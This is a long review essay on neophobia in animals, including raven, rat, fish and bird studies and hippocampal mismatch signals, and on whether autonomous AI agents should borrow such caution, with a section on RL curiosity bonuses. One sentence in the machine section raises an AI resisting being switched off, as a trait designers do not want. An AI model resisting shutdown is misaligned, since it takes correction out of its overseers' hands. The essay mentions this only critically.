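# Novelty-Induced Caution in Animals as a Model for Cautious Artificial Agents

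## What animals do when they meet something new

Many animals become cautious when they meet an unfamiliar object, food or place. They stop, keep their distance and gather information before they touch anything, and most relax if nothing bad happens. Biologists have recorded this in insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals. Psychologists and neuroscientists have explained it in several competing ways, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether machines that act on their own should have something like it.

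Ravens show the whole sequence when they approach a carcass. For *Why Do Ravens Fear Their Food?*, Heinrich (1988) put out 135 meat piles and animal carcasses, mostly in the winter woods of western Maine, and watched them for 1,520 hours. A raven coming to a new bait typically landed on the snow 5 to 10 meters away and walked slowly toward it, stopping often to examine it. Within about 5 meters, it began to leap suddenly upward, beating its wings once or more, and took a few steps between leaps. When it finally pecked the bait, it immediately flew off, sometimes for several hours. When it returned, it made the same leaps but landed on the carcass. It stopped leaping permanently once it had begun to feed.

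The birds waited longer before touching unfamiliar carcasses in the snow. They pecked at local animals (a moose, a deer, a beaver, two hares) within 7 hours of discovering them, but left four Holstein cattle and two sheep, which these ravens had probably never seen, untouched for 25 to 74 hours. Eleven carcasses make a small sample, but the two ranges are far apart.

A mouse approaches a new object and retreats from it in repeated short bouts. Early on, it often stretches its nose toward the object while keeping its hindquarters back, a posture called stretch-attend. Researchers call this wary information gathering "risk assessment". They distinguish these cautious approaches from later, confident ones, in which the mouse lets its tail come near the object.

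### Aversion and attraction together

Neophobia is aversion to something because it is unfamiliar, and neophilia is attraction to unfamiliar things. An animal can apparently show both at once, so a more curious animal may not be a less fearful one. Heinrich hand-reared two groups of raven nestlings, six birds in all, and staged 69 encounters with new animals and objects. The birds approached any strange thing within minutes of its arrival in the cage, whether or not it was edible and even when they had just eaten their fill. Yet each time, the bird that went first also showed wariness, making the same leaps as its wild relatives.

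The 69 encounters are slightly weaker evidence than their number suggests. In each group the same bird always made the first contact, so the encounters show the behavior of only two ravens, and Heinrich suspected that seeing their keeper handle the objects had made the birds bolder. Other work supports the same conclusion, though. *Seizing opportunities*, a study of Goffin's cockatoos, treats neophobia and neophilia as separate responses, shaped by different selection pressures and possibly regulated by different genes. On this view, an animal's hesitation results from two opposing tendencies, and a long delay can come from strong aversion or weak interest.

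Experimenters try to measure attraction to a new object separately from aversion to it by changing where they put the object. *Energy Reserves, Information Need and a Pinch of Personality Determine Decision-Making* describes two such tests on blue tits. In one, the researchers put a small colored pyramid on a perch where the bird had nothing to gain. A bird that came and touched it did so out of interest, and its attraction must have outweighed its aversion. In the other, they put a cotton mop beside the feeder. The bird then had a reason to come close whatever it thought of the mop, so the delay before it fed was a measure of its aversion.

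### The latency test

In the standard test of neophobia, experimenters place familiar food beside an unfamiliar object and time how long the animal takes to reach the food. They compare this latency with that of a control trial without the object.

Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*, measured object neophobia in 26 wild-caught house sparrows. Each bird fasted overnight. In the morning the researchers returned its food dish with a novel object in, on, over or around it (a gold bell, a drink umbrella, a chain of paperclips), left the room and filmed for an hour. They timed how long the sparrow took to lower its head and peck. The birds took longer with every kind of object than with the plain dish, and each bird's delay was fairly consistent across objects. The method is simple enough to repeat across many species, as the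 ManyBirds Project has done in a large comparison described in Scientific Frontline's *Major new study discovers diet and migratory behavior shape neophobia* (2025).

Greggor, Thornton and Clayton (2015) complained in *Neophobia is not only avoidance* that psychologists and behavioral ecologists had used latency tests to measure everything from anxiety to wariness of predators, with conflicting results, until it was unclear what the tests measured. One difficulty is that an animal's delay in entering a new area may reflect how much it wants to explore as well as how afraid it is, as Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026) point out in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*. Putting food beside a new object makes the animals' motives more uniform, and Dusang and colleagues added food to their test of new places for this reason, but the delay then also depends on hunger.

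Hunger seems to lower caution itself, separately from raising the value of food. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) let hungry and well-fed mice explore an object that was not food. The hungry mice approached it no more often, but they stayed longer and exposed their tails to it for more of that time. They also released less dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the tail of the striatum, a brain region where dopamine release appears to track potential threats. When the researchers used light to trigger that release in hungry mice near the object, the mice spent less time with it, yet afterwards they ate as much as the controls. A control trial with the plain dish can therefore correct for hunger's effect on the value of food, but not for its effect on caution.

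Neophobia may not be a single trait. Dusang and colleagues let the same sparrows enter an unfamiliar cage to reach a familiar dish, and found no significant correlation between a bird's caution there and its caution beside new objects. With 26 birds, the study can't rule out a modest link. The two feeding delays correlated at 0.33 (p = 0.094), which could be chance or a real effect. Still, the result makes it risky to call an animal "neophobic" in general based on one test, and the same would apply to a machine.

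### Novelty, surprise and uncertainty

Novelty, surprise and uncertainty are distinct, though people conflate them in ordinary speech. Something is novel if the animal has never encountered it before, and surprising if it contradicts what the animal predicted. An animal is uncertain when it does not know something that matters, such as whether the thing in front of it bites. Kamath and colleagues produced surprise with little novelty by dropping chocolate pellets at random into an arena. The mice had encountered the pellets the day before, but never in the arena. An animal can also be uncertain without novelty or surprise. For example, a fox may know a farmyard well and still not know where the dog is tonight.

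*Avoidance of New Objects by the Black Rat, Rattus rattus* (Wallace and Barnett, 1990) suggests how much these distinctions matter. Wallace and Barnett housed wild-born rats one at a time in four-armed mazes. Sixteen rats first got used to a small metal or glass object in each of two arms. Each day after that, the experimenters replaced the object in one of these arms with a kind the rat had never seen, and the rats entered that arm as promptly as before. Eight other rats got used to empty arms. When objects appeared there, most of these rats delayed entering, some for the full 12 days of the experiment. Once a rat had entered, it visited as often and stayed as long as it had when the arm was empty.

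Every replacement in the first group was novel, but novelty alone did not hold the rats back. They held back when an object appeared in a place where there had been none. They may have been reacting to a broken expectation about that place, but Wallace and Barnett could not exclude a simpler explanation, that rats respond to the amount of change and that swapping one small object for another changed too little to make them cautious. Barnett, who introduced the word "neophobia" for this behavior in 1958, later restricted it to unfamiliar objects in a familiar environment. Few researchers now keep to that restriction, and Dorfman and colleagues move further from it. They argue that no stimulus is ever wholly new to an animal, because its brain immediately classifies the stimulus by its similarity to earlier experience. If they are right, novelty is a matter of degree and depends on the animal's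 memory.

The psychologists Jeffrey Gray and Neil McNaughton also distinguish fear, which serves to get an animal out of danger, from anxiety, which arises when it has to go toward danger. The raven shows something like fear when it pecks and flies off, and something like anxiety when it walks back to the bait. The walk back is an approach-avoidance conflict, in which the same place or thing offers both possible gain and possible harm. Dorfman and colleagues use "fear" more broadly, for any internal state that makes an animal act to reduce the effect of something aversive, including its reluctance to eat bitter food. Henry, Wilson and Lattin, in *Neural substrates and neuroendocrine mechanisms underlying neophobia in vertebrates*, find that researchers define neophobia inconsistently, and so urge them to distinguish it from both neophilia and anxiety.

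### Curiosity without hesitation in machines

In AI, an agent is a system that chooses actions toward a goal and acts on its surroundings. It may be a program moving through a simulated maze, a robot, or a language model that can operate a computer. Engineers often train agents by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards or penalizes them for the results of their actions. Some agents also have a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often if the agent takes a particular action. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) reduces a world model to two parts: the states of the environment that matter but that the agent cannot observe directly, and a rule for how those states change with its actions. The difference between what the model predicted and what the agent then observed is the prediction error.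 This error comes partly from epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more experience could reduce, and partly from chance, which experience cannot remove.

RL has a well-known difficulty with unfamiliar territory. If reward is rare, an agent that only repeats what has paid so far may never find it. A common remedy is a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for going where things are new. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace one family of such bonuses to two papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The simplest version pays the agent its own prediction error:

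bonus = ‖ predicted next state − observed next state ‖

The bars stand for the distance between the two. Where the world model predicts badly the bonus is large, so training draws the agent there. The model then improves, the bonus shrinks and the agent moves on. This works until the agent finds something that nobody can predict. In front of a television showing static the error never falls, and the agent stays there indefinitely, a failure known as the "noisy TV" problem. Schmidhuber's second version therefore paid for the drop in error after one step of learning. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate how much error would remain however long the agent practiced, and subtract that estimate:

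bonus = current error − estimated irreducible error

The remainder approximates the epistemic part. In a small test grid that mixed learnable and random events, this produced a more accurate world model than the older bonuses did, and produced it faster.

All three versions make unfamiliar things attractive. They differ in which unfamiliar things they reward an agent for visiting, and none includes a term for the chance that the visit does damage. An agent trained on such a bonus alone and placed in Heinrich's snow would have no reason to stop at 5 meters. It would head for the strange carcass because its predictions are worst there. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, observe that work on novelty in reinforcement learning has mostly concerned neophilia, with far fewer computational studies of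 neophobia. Leaving out the risk does little harm in a simulated maze, where the programmer can restart the run, but an agent that deletes files, moves money or drives a car cannot count on a restart. Animals interest designers mainly because they too have to learn about unfamiliar things when a single bad encounter can kill them.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for neuroscientists and funders, is the fullest statement of the wider program of borrowing from brains. It uses the AI company DeepMind's division of technical safety into three parts, and includes safe exploration of unknown environments and "knowing what you do not know" under one of them, robustness. Its methods range from simulating whole brains to working out what the brain rewards and penalizes, and Mineault and colleagues concede that many are still at an early stage. Because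 humans wage war and judge with bias, they propose isolating useful properties of brains rather than copying brains wholesale. They also distinguish the task a brain solves, the procedure it uses, and the tissue that carries out the procedure. In principle, one could borrow any of these without the others.

It is difficult to choose which parts of animal caution to copy in a machine. Mineault and colleagues describe animals as exploring "while maintaining self-preservation", but few designers want a machine that resists being switched off. Pezzulo and colleagues note that animals build their world models by acting, from the start of life, whereas today's AI systems learn mostly from data that someone else selected. An animal's caution governs what it will learn next, but caution may have no obvious role in a system that doesn't choose what it learns from.

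How much of the animal's equipment a machine would need depends on why the animal hesitates. Ecologists ask when hesitation pays, given the meals it costs. Five further accounts concern what produces it:

- The hippocampus, a brain region central to memory, detects that a prediction has failed.
- A behavioral inhibition system halts action when goals conflict.
- Wariness is the mildest stage of defense against predators.
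- The brain chemical norepinephrine marks a surprise so large that old rules may no longer hold.
- The animal is making a reasonable gamble, trading information against a small chance of death.

Designers have drawn two proposals from this material. One would give agents something like fear, and the other would make them cautious through uncertainty alone, with nothing at stake for the agent itself. Supporters of the two proposals disagree about whether current agents lack hesitation, what would restore it, whether an agent can safely become less cautious as things become familiar, and whether caution can exist without a drive to survive.

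## Novelty as a sign of danger: the ecological view

Ecologists mostly think an animal's neophobia depends on how much harm unfamiliar things have done, whether by killing members of its species or by injuring the animal or its neighbors. An animal that avoids everything new for a while has time to learn which new things matter without risking a fatal first mistake. One statement of this view, on Oxford University Press's OUPblog, is that "extreme fear may be highly rational" when an animal cannot tell what its surroundings hold. By the same reasoning, animals in safe places should be less cautious, since avoidance makes them miss meals. Aquatic prey fit this pattern, since those living among numerous and varied predators strongly avoid an unfamiliar cue that members of the same species from safer waters ignore.

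### Greenberg's two hypotheses

Two hypotheses about why some species are more neophobic than others originated with the ornithologist Russell Greenberg. According to the Neophobia Threshold Hypothesis, neophobia limits the range of foods and habitats a species uses, because a bird that avoids unfamiliar food and places rarely discovers new ones. Specialists, which eat few kinds of food or use few habitats, should therefore be more neophobic than generalists. According to the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis, neophobia protects animals from danger, so species whose habitats are risky or unfamiliar to them should be the most neophobic.

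Both hypotheses could be true, but caution leads to a narrow niche in the Neophobia Threshold Hypothesis and results from the niche in the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis. Novelty is a sign of danger only in the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis. The Neophobia Threshold Hypothesis is about what an animal gives up by avoiding novelty.

The ManyBirds Project tested both. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, ran latency tests on 1,439 birds from 136 species and 25 taxonomic orders, with 129 collaborators at 77 institutions. Each bird had a control trial and a trial with a new object, usually within 48 hours of each other. The object was a third to half the size of the bird, combined several textures and four colors, and had nothing resembling eyes. The team then tested whether the extra delay the object caused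 was associated with a species' diet, migration, habitat, territoriality, body mass or domestication, accounting for the tendency of related species to resemble each other.

The extra delay was about 62 seconds shorter for each additional kind of food in a species' diet, on a scale from one to seven (95% credible interval 13 to 109 seconds), and about 136 seconds shorter in species that do not migrate than in migrants (6 to 275 seconds). These differences are noticeable in trials that the team expected to last up to 20 minutes, though the second interval nearly reaches zero. Neither body mass nor living in places that people have altered made a detectable difference. The habitat result counts against the idea that birds move into cities because they were less neophobic to begin with.

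The result for diet is firmer than the result for migration, although Miller and colleagues call the support for both hypotheses robust. When they analyzed the trials with and without the object separately, migrants were about 104 seconds slower to feed even without the object. The further delay that the object added was not reliably longer in migrants (p = 0.086), so migrants may simply be slower to feed in a test. The effect of diet did depend on the object. Migration is also an awkward test of the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis, because the team reasoned that a migrant stays too briefly in any one place to learn what is safe there, but one could as easily have guessed that a bird that passes through so many places gets used to new things.

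A correlation across species cannot show what caused what. Neophobia may have kept some birds on a narrow diet, a narrow diet may have favored neophobia, or specialists may just encounter less variety and find any change more alarming. The study also used migration as a rough proxy for danger instead of measuring danger directly. Ninety percent of the birds lived in laboratories and zoos. A zoo bird of a migratory species has probably never migrated, so any difference from other species is more likely to be inherited. But species also differ in how well they tolerate captivity, and stress alone may make a bird slower to feed. Showing that danger causes caution would require an experiment that varies the level of danger.

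### Making an animal fear anything new

When a predator tears a fish's skin, the skin releases chemicals into the water that frighten other members of the species. A fish that detects these alarm cues can tell that something has attacked nearby, but not what. In 2013 Grant Brown, Maud Ferrari and colleagues gave young fish and tadpoles alarm cues several times a day for four days. The animals then feared any unfamiliar odor, while others kept without alarm cues did not. Researchers call this risk-induced neophobia.

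Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues (2015), in *Living in a risky world*, followed the effect in whitetail damselfish on the Great Barrier Reef. These fish drift in the open sea as larvae and then settle on a reef, where predators eat more than 60% of them within a day or two. The researchers caught fish that were just about to settle. Newly caught fish fed and moved less after smelling a predator, a harmless plant-eating fish or almond extract, with about the same response to each, but they ignored plain seawater. Fish that had spent ten days in the laboratory with no sign of predators ignored all of these smells.

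So these damselfish arrive afraid of anything new and lose that fear in safe conditions, but alarm cues sustain it. Newly caught fish that received these cues three times a day for four days still feared an unfamiliar predator's odor two weeks later. When fish received the same treatment after ten safe days, the fear returned but disappeared within about a week.

Laboratory zebrafish can become more fearful of novelty after repeated exposure to signs of danger. In *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024) used adults from a stock that had bred in captivity for generations. They added alarm cues to some tanks 15 times over five days, and plain water to others. A day later, they moved 60 of the fish one at a time to a tank of a different size and shape. Fish exposed to alarm cues swam less, stayed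 near the bottom and took longer to reach the surface. Over eight minutes, the control fish began to swim more, but the exposed fish did not. In a second experiment, on 80 fish, the exposed fish also reacted fearfully to the odor of rainbow trout, which they had never encountered. The control fish reacted to it no more than to water.

The fear extends beyond odors. Brown, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-induced neophobia*, signaled danger to young convict cichlids either by smell or with a model bird, and in both cases the fish came to avoid unfamiliar sights as well as unfamiliar smells. Meuthen, Baldauf and colleagues (2016), in *Predator-induced neophobia in juvenile cichlids*, exposed another cichlid species to alarm cues from the time of hatching. At two months, these fish bunched more tightly after an unfamiliar physical disturbance than fish raised with plain water or with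 another species' alarm cues. The comparison with another species' cues makes it less likely that just any strange chemical in the water would have had the same effect.

Evidence from the wild shows the same pattern, although exposure to danger was not randomly assigned. *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior* compares poison frog tadpoles from natural pools. The 48 that had lived with predatory dragonfly larvae moved less in a new environment than the 169 that had not, and they took longer to leave a shelter the first time they were tested.

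Age limits the effect in some species. Joyce, Demers and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-induced neophobia is constrained by ontogeny in juvenile convict cichlids*, found that cichlids exposed to alarm cues as eggs were still neophobic 21 days later. Juveniles were neophobic one day after the treatment but not after 21 days, and adults showed no neophobia. The zebrafish were a year old, so the effect can still occur in some adult fish.

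### Whether the fear saves lives

The ecological view depends on fearful animals living longer, and in several experiments fearful fish did. Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues (2015), in *Background level of risk and the survival of predator-naive prey*, found that four days of high risk helped young damselfish survive among unfamiliar predators on a natural reef. McCormick, Chivers and colleagues (2016), in *Habitat degradation disrupts neophobia in juvenile coral reef fish*, found that on live coral, fish made neophobic by alarm cues kept closer to shelter and survived four times better than controls. On degraded coral the cues did not make the fish neophobic, and many more died.

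Whether a risky past helps also depends on the predator. In *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators*, Crane, Chivers and Ferrari (2018) exposed wood frog eggs to alarm cues twice a day until shortly before hatching. Two weeks after hatching, they put each tadpole in a container with either a fishing spider or an adult diving beetle. Exposed tadpoles survived nearly twice as long as unexposed ones with the spiders, but did not survive longer with the beetles. The experiment used only 13 predators of each kind, but earlier experiments that Crane and colleagues review show a similar difference between predators. The table lists these results alongside damselfish survival in outdoor pools, from *Living in a risky world*.

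| Prey | Predator | How it hunts | Survival after a high-risk past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood frog tadpoles | Fishing spider | Ambush | Better |
| Wood frog tadpoles | Diving beetle larvae | Ambush | Better |
| Wood frog tadpoles | Adult diving beetle | Ambush and pursuit | No different |
| Wood frog tadpoles | Non-native crayfish and trout | Pursuit | Worse |
| Toad tadpoles | Dragonfly nymphs, diving beetle larvae | Ambush | Better |
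| Toad tadpoles | Giant water bugs | Ambush and pursuit | No different |
| Damselfish | Lizardfish | Ambush | Better |
| Damselfish | Moonwrasse | Pursuit | Better |

Crane and colleagues think that a risky past makes tadpoles move less. A still tadpole seldom comes within reach of a predator that waits for prey, but it is an easy target for one that hunts. Most of the tadpoles' native predators wait, so keeping still usually protects them, but it becomes dangerous where trout are introduced. The damselfish do not fit this pattern, perhaps because they did not rely on stillness alone. In *Living in a risky world*, high-risk fish also began to flee about 60% faster from an object dropped into the water. These quicker escapes may have saved them, so their survival is not clear evidence that neophobia protects fish.

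### Fear of the new, or fear of the familiar spread wider

Dorfman and colleagues, who argue that nothing is ever wholly new to an animal, explain the same behavior without any special fear of novelty. They picture everything an animal could meet on a map, with similar things close together. An animal is born fearing a few large areas of this map, such as "long things that slither". These areas shrink as it meets harmless examples and learns to suppress the fear (extinction). Bad experiences add new areas, because an animal hurt by one thing also comes to fear things like it (generalization). Fear spreads furthest from severe experiences and early ones. The animal backs away from an unfamiliar object that falls inside a feared area, which an observer records as neophobia, but stays calm if the object falls outside.

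On this account, neophobia is innate fear plus generalized learned fear, minus whatever fear extinction has removed. Four things can make one animal more neophobic than another: its innate fears, its bad experiences, its good experiences with frightening things, and how readily it learns and generalizes. For example, domestic rats and birds are less neophobic than their wild relatives even when both grow up in the same conditions. Neither group has had bad experiences to generalize from, so Dorfman and colleagues conclude that domestication weakened innate fears. The account would also explain why the black rats described earlier ignored a new object that replaced a familiar one, since the new object resembled something harmless.

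Dorfman and colleagues propose a sequence of experiments for finding out why two populations differ, such as city birds and country birds:

1. Raise birds from both populations in the laboratory. If the difference remains, their innate fears differ.
2. If it disappears, give both groups the same bad experiences. If only one group becomes more neophobic, the two differ in how they learn or generalize.
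3. If both become equally neophobic, the difference in the wild came from what the birds had lived through.

This would sort out the causes if the model is right, but testing the model itself would require an experiment that varies similarity and novelty separately. Researchers could raise fish from the egg, so that they knew everything the fish had encountered, and pair alarm cues with one odor. They would then test the fish with other odors, all equally unfamiliar, ranging from very similar to the dangerous one to completely unlike it. If the fear is generalized, it should fall steadily as similarity decreases and reach zero for an odor that resembles nothing the fish or its ancestors had reason to fear. If novelty is frightening in itself, some fear should remain even for the least similar odor and fade only as the fish become familiar with it. Both accounts could be partly right, in which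 case the fear remaining for the least similar odor would measure how much novelty contributes.

The existing experiments come close to this but do not settle the question. In most of them, researchers injected both the alarm cue and the test stimulus into the water as odors, so generalization from one to the other is an easy explanation. Generalization less easily explains why fish that smelled danger then avoided an unfamiliar sight or an unfamiliar tank. Dorfman and colleagues can answer that a bad enough experience generalizes very widely. But if fear can spread from the smell of injured skin to the shape of a tank, similarity explains very little, and the account is hard to distinguish from plain fear of novelty. The damselfish's reaction to almond extract also suggests fear of novelty, since almonds have never harmed damselfish. However, those fish had spent about three weeks in the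 open sea and a night in a trap, so nobody knows what they had already learned to fear.

Dorfman and colleagues also predict that a new object will delay nocturnal prey animals equally on bright and dark nights, although many of these animals are in more danger under a full moon. Their reason is that moonlight changes neither an animal's innate fears nor its experience. On a simple reading of the ecological view, neophobia would follow the danger of the moment, so the delay would be longer on bright nights.

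### Where the setting is wrong

If past danger determines an animal's caution, the caution will be wrong when the danger changes. Introduced predators are the best-known case. *Predation cues induce predator specific changes in olfactory neurons encoding defensive responses* describes earlier work in which agile frog tadpoles reacted strongly to the scent of native dragonfly larvae but not at all to that of a non-native crayfish. The crayfish's scent was new to the tadpoles, so they should have reacted to it if novelty always frightened animals. Many prey seem to become wary of new things only after something has signaled danger. They can then learn to recognize the particular threat, though in the wild they must survive the encounter to benefit. *Widespread learned predator recognition to an alien predator across populations* reports such learning in spadefoot toad tadpoles, which recognized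 an introduced crayfish after researchers paired its scent with alarm cues.

Island animals can become tame when danger is absent for many generations. Charles Darwin found the birds of the Galápagos so tame that he pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. He wrote that people in the Falklands killed the native wolf by holding out meat in one hand and a knife in the other. The wolf was extinct within about half a century. This tameness is mostly a lack of fear of predators, and only partly a lack of neophobia. But the birds and the wolf had never met armed people, and they lacked the general wariness that might have made up for their inexperience.

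Too much caution also harms animals, though the harm is harder to see than a death. Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023), in *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, put fish flakes in a white plastic enclosure in 42 river pools in Trinidad, where guppies live among many predators. In about a fifth of the pools, no guppy entered the enclosure during any of the trials, which lasted up to five minutes each. An animal that avoids new things also loses time for courtship and defending its territory, and it may never find a better place to feed or nest.

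The guppies' caution varied with the speed of the water, the size of the pool and the makeup of the streambed. Feyten and colleagues interpret this as an effect of uncertainty, because these conditions change how well a guppy can smell or see its surroundings, and so how well it can predict an attack. If they are right, caution depends on both the level of danger and how much the animal can find out.

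### What an artificial agent has no record of

An animal begins life with some estimate of how dangerous unfamiliar things are. Formal models call this estimate a hazard prior, in animals and artificial agents alike. A damselfish seems to start with a high one, probably because so many earlier damselfish died on reefs. Alarm cues from injured neighbors then keep the estimate high, and it falls when few neighbors are getting hurt.

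An artificial agent has no ancestors that died from approaching the wrong thing and no injured neighbors whose alarm cues could warn it. A designer could copy the whole mechanism of animal hesitation, including the stretched approach and the retreat, and still not know how strong to make it. The designer has to supply the hazard prior, and the right value depends on where the agent will work.

Alarm cues suggest one way to supply it. They signal harm to others, which makes an animal more cautious before it has been hurt itself, even when the cause of the harm is unknown. Records of accidents involving similar agents could do the same for a machine. However, the degraded reef shows that an agent that relies on such warnings is vulnerable when they stop working.

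An agent's level of caution also does not determine what it should do when it is cautious. The tadpoles keep still, which works against spiders but fails against trout. A delivery robot that stops whenever it meets something strange is safe at the top of a staircase but not on a railroad crossing. The damselfish results also suggest that where an agent gets its early experience matters. Ten days in a safe tank removed the fish's fear of new odors, and later warnings restored it only briefly. An agent that adjusts its own caution during months in a harmless test environment might likewise be deployed with a level of caution that suits only the test.

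## Novelty as a failed prediction: the hippocampal comparator

An animal's history of danger may determine how cautious it is, but it must notice that something is unfamiliar before it can hesitate. Many neuroscientists place this step in the hippocampus, deep in each temporal lobe. They propose that the hippocampus uses memory to predict what comes next and compares the prediction with sensory input. If the two differ, its activity rises, and the animal stops and pays attention. This rise is called a mismatch signal, and the mechanism that produces it is called a comparator. If this account is right, an animal should react more to a broken expectation than to newness alone.

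### From fading responses to a stop signal

According to *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* (Numan, 2015), the neuroscientist Olga Vinogradova was probably the first to work out the idea in full. She recorded from single neurons in CA3, a subdivision of the hippocampus, while rabbits heard tones and clicks or saw flashing lights. About 60% of the neurons fired less when a stimulus came on, and about 40% fired more. These responses faded as the stimulus repeated (habituation), but a slight change in a tone's pitch or length brought them back, which fatigue in the neurons could not explain. Vinogradova concluded that the neurons were responding to a mismatch between the stimulus and a stored trace of earlier ones.

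Her comparator detected changes in sensation, while the one Jeffrey Gray proposed in 1982 could halt an action. Gray located it in the subiculum, the main output area of the hippocampus. As Numan summarizes the theory, the subiculum receives information about the animal's surroundings, the movement it intends and the outcome it expects. If the actual outcome matches the expected one, the animal carries on. If not, an error signal goes to the regions that plan movement, and they stop the action. Gray later came to think that the hippocampus detects conflict between goals more generally, but the 1982 version already gives a reason why novelty would make an animal pause.

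It also predicts that an animal with a damaged comparator will keep doing things that no longer work, and animals with damage to the hippocampus or its connections often do. Numan, who proposed a similar comparator before Gray, doubts that these animals have lost the ability to stop. In one task, an animal earns food only if it waits a set time between lever presses. Rats and cats with this damage press too early, but they wait normally when an external cue marks the end of the interval, so they can still hold back. They seem to lack a running memory of what they have just done and what should follow. If so, the hippocampus signals the need to stop, and other regions inhibit the action.

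### The circuit, step by step

Lisman and Grace (2005), in *The Hippocampal-VTA Loop*, connected the comparator to neurons that release dopamine. They thought the comparison probably happens in CA1, another subdivision of the hippocampus. Suppose a rat turns a corner on a route it knows:

1. The sights and smells of the corner reach the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway from the rest of the cortex into the hippocampus.
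2. Part of this information goes on to CA3, where neurons connect densely with one another. A few familiar cues can reactivate a whole stored sequence there, including what the rat met next on earlier trips. That is the prediction.
3. The entorhinal cortex also connects directly to CA1, and this route carries what the rat perceives now.
4. CA1 receives the prediction from CA3 as well, and its activity rises if the two inputs disagree.
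5. CA1 excites the subiculum, which excites the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. The accumbens then inhibits the ventral pallidum, which normally restrains dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) of the midbrain. With less restraint, more of these neurons become active.
6. Some of the dopamine reaches the hippocampus, where it strengthens connections between neurons. The rat remembers the change, so the next prediction is more accurate.

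The loop would explain why a rat reacts to a change and why the reaction fades if nothing else happens. Experiments on rats support each half of the loop. In one that Lisman and Grace describe, dopamine rose in the accumbens when rats entered a previously closed part of their cage. The rise almost disappeared when the experimenters silenced the ventral subiculum with a toxin. In another, a weak burst of electrical stimulation strengthened the connections from CA3 to CA1 in rats that had just moved to a new cage, but not in rats that stayed in a familiar one. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors prevented the strengthening. The timing is also consistent with the loop, since the hippocampus can respond differently to expected and unexpected sounds in under a tenth of a second.

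Researchers have disagreed about where the comparison happens. Vinogradova's *Hippocampus as comparator* (2001) puts it in CA3, while Lisman and Grace admit that the site is uncertain. Gray puts it in the subiculum, but Numan prefers CA1, partly because CA1 neurons change the timing of their firing when a rat explores a new environment and subiculum neurons do not.

### Moved platforms and reordered pictures

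In 2002, Marianne Fyhn and colleagues separated the effect of a broken expectation from that of novelty alone. As Numan describes the experiment, rats learned to find an escape platform in a ring-shaped pool, and the observed CA1 neurons became fairly quiet. The experimenters then moved the platform, and the neurons fired more when the rats found it in its new place. In a control condition, the platform moved on every trial, and the neurons did not fire more. Rats in both conditions found the platform somewhere new, but only those whose platform had previously stayed in one place had a firm expectation of where it would be.

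Vinogradova tested the circuit more directly by cutting the fibers from CA3 to CA1. *Hippocampal Hyperactivity as a Druggable Circuit-Level Origin of Aberrant Salience in Schizophrenia* (Kätzel, Wolff and colleagues, 2020) reports that CA1 neurons normally habituated to a repeated stimulus, but after the cut they stopped habituating and their responses to familiar stimuli grew. This would be expected if CA3 supplies the prediction, because without a prediction every stimulus is unexpected. But the cut also removes one of the two main inputs to CA1, which could have made the neurons more excitable for other reasons.

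The effects of damage to the whole hippocampus also fit the comparator account. In another experiment that Kätzel and colleagues review, animals learned two sequences, each a particular sound followed by a particular light. When the experimenters swapped the lights, normal animals turned toward the stimuli again, as animals do when something catches their attention, but animals without a working hippocampus did not. Every sound and light was familiar, so only the new pairings could have surprised the normal animals.

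Dharshan Kumaran and Eleanor Maguire (2006) studied people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Participants saw four pictures of objects in a row (Gross, 2006, *How the Human Brain Detects Unexpected Events*). They then saw the same four pictures again, either in the same order, with the last two reversed, or in an entirely new order. When the last two were reversed, activity in the hippocampus rose as the third picture appeared. The entirely new order produced no such rise, although it was more novel, presumably because its first picture ruled out any prediction about the rest. In a separate experiment, people reacted markedly more slowly when the last two pictures were reversed.

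fMRI is too slow to show whether the hippocampus responds early or only after other regions have noticed the change. Chen, Dastjerdi and colleagues (2013) recorded from electrodes inside the human brain and found that slow rhythmic activity in the hippocampus increased rapidly after a prediction failed. The adjacent perirhinal cortex showed no such change, so the signal probably arises within the hippocampus.

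### Remembered episodes and general knowledge

All these predictions came from something specific that the animal or person had recently learned, but many everyday expectations come from general knowledge. Someone who sees flowers go into a washing machine is surprised because of years of doing laundry, not because they remember a particular wash. *Hippocampal mismatch signals are based on episodic memories and not schematic knowledge* (Varga, Raykov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the hippocampus also responds to this kind of surprise.

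The study used two versions of each of 34 everyday scenes, differing in one action that was either typical (clothes go into the washing machine) or odd (flowers go in). In the scanner, each participant watched half the scenes in the typical version and half in the odd one. Their earlier viewing determined which action was unexpected, and why.

| Watched beforehand | Unexpected action | What it contradicted | Hippocampus | Midbrain dopamine areas |
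|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (36 people) | Odd | General knowledge | No difference | More active |
| Typical versions (33 people) | Odd | General knowledge and memory of the clip | More active | More active |
| Odd versions (30 people) | Typical | Memory of the clip | More active | No reliable difference |

The hippocampal response was large in both groups that had watched the clips before, about one standard deviation. In people who had not, it was negligible (0.12), and the data favored no effect by nearly five to one. Varga and colleagues had publicly predicted the opposite before that experiment, which makes the result more convincing. The flowers did increase activity elsewhere, in cortical networks that direct attention and retrieve relevant knowledge and in the amygdala, a region important in fear.

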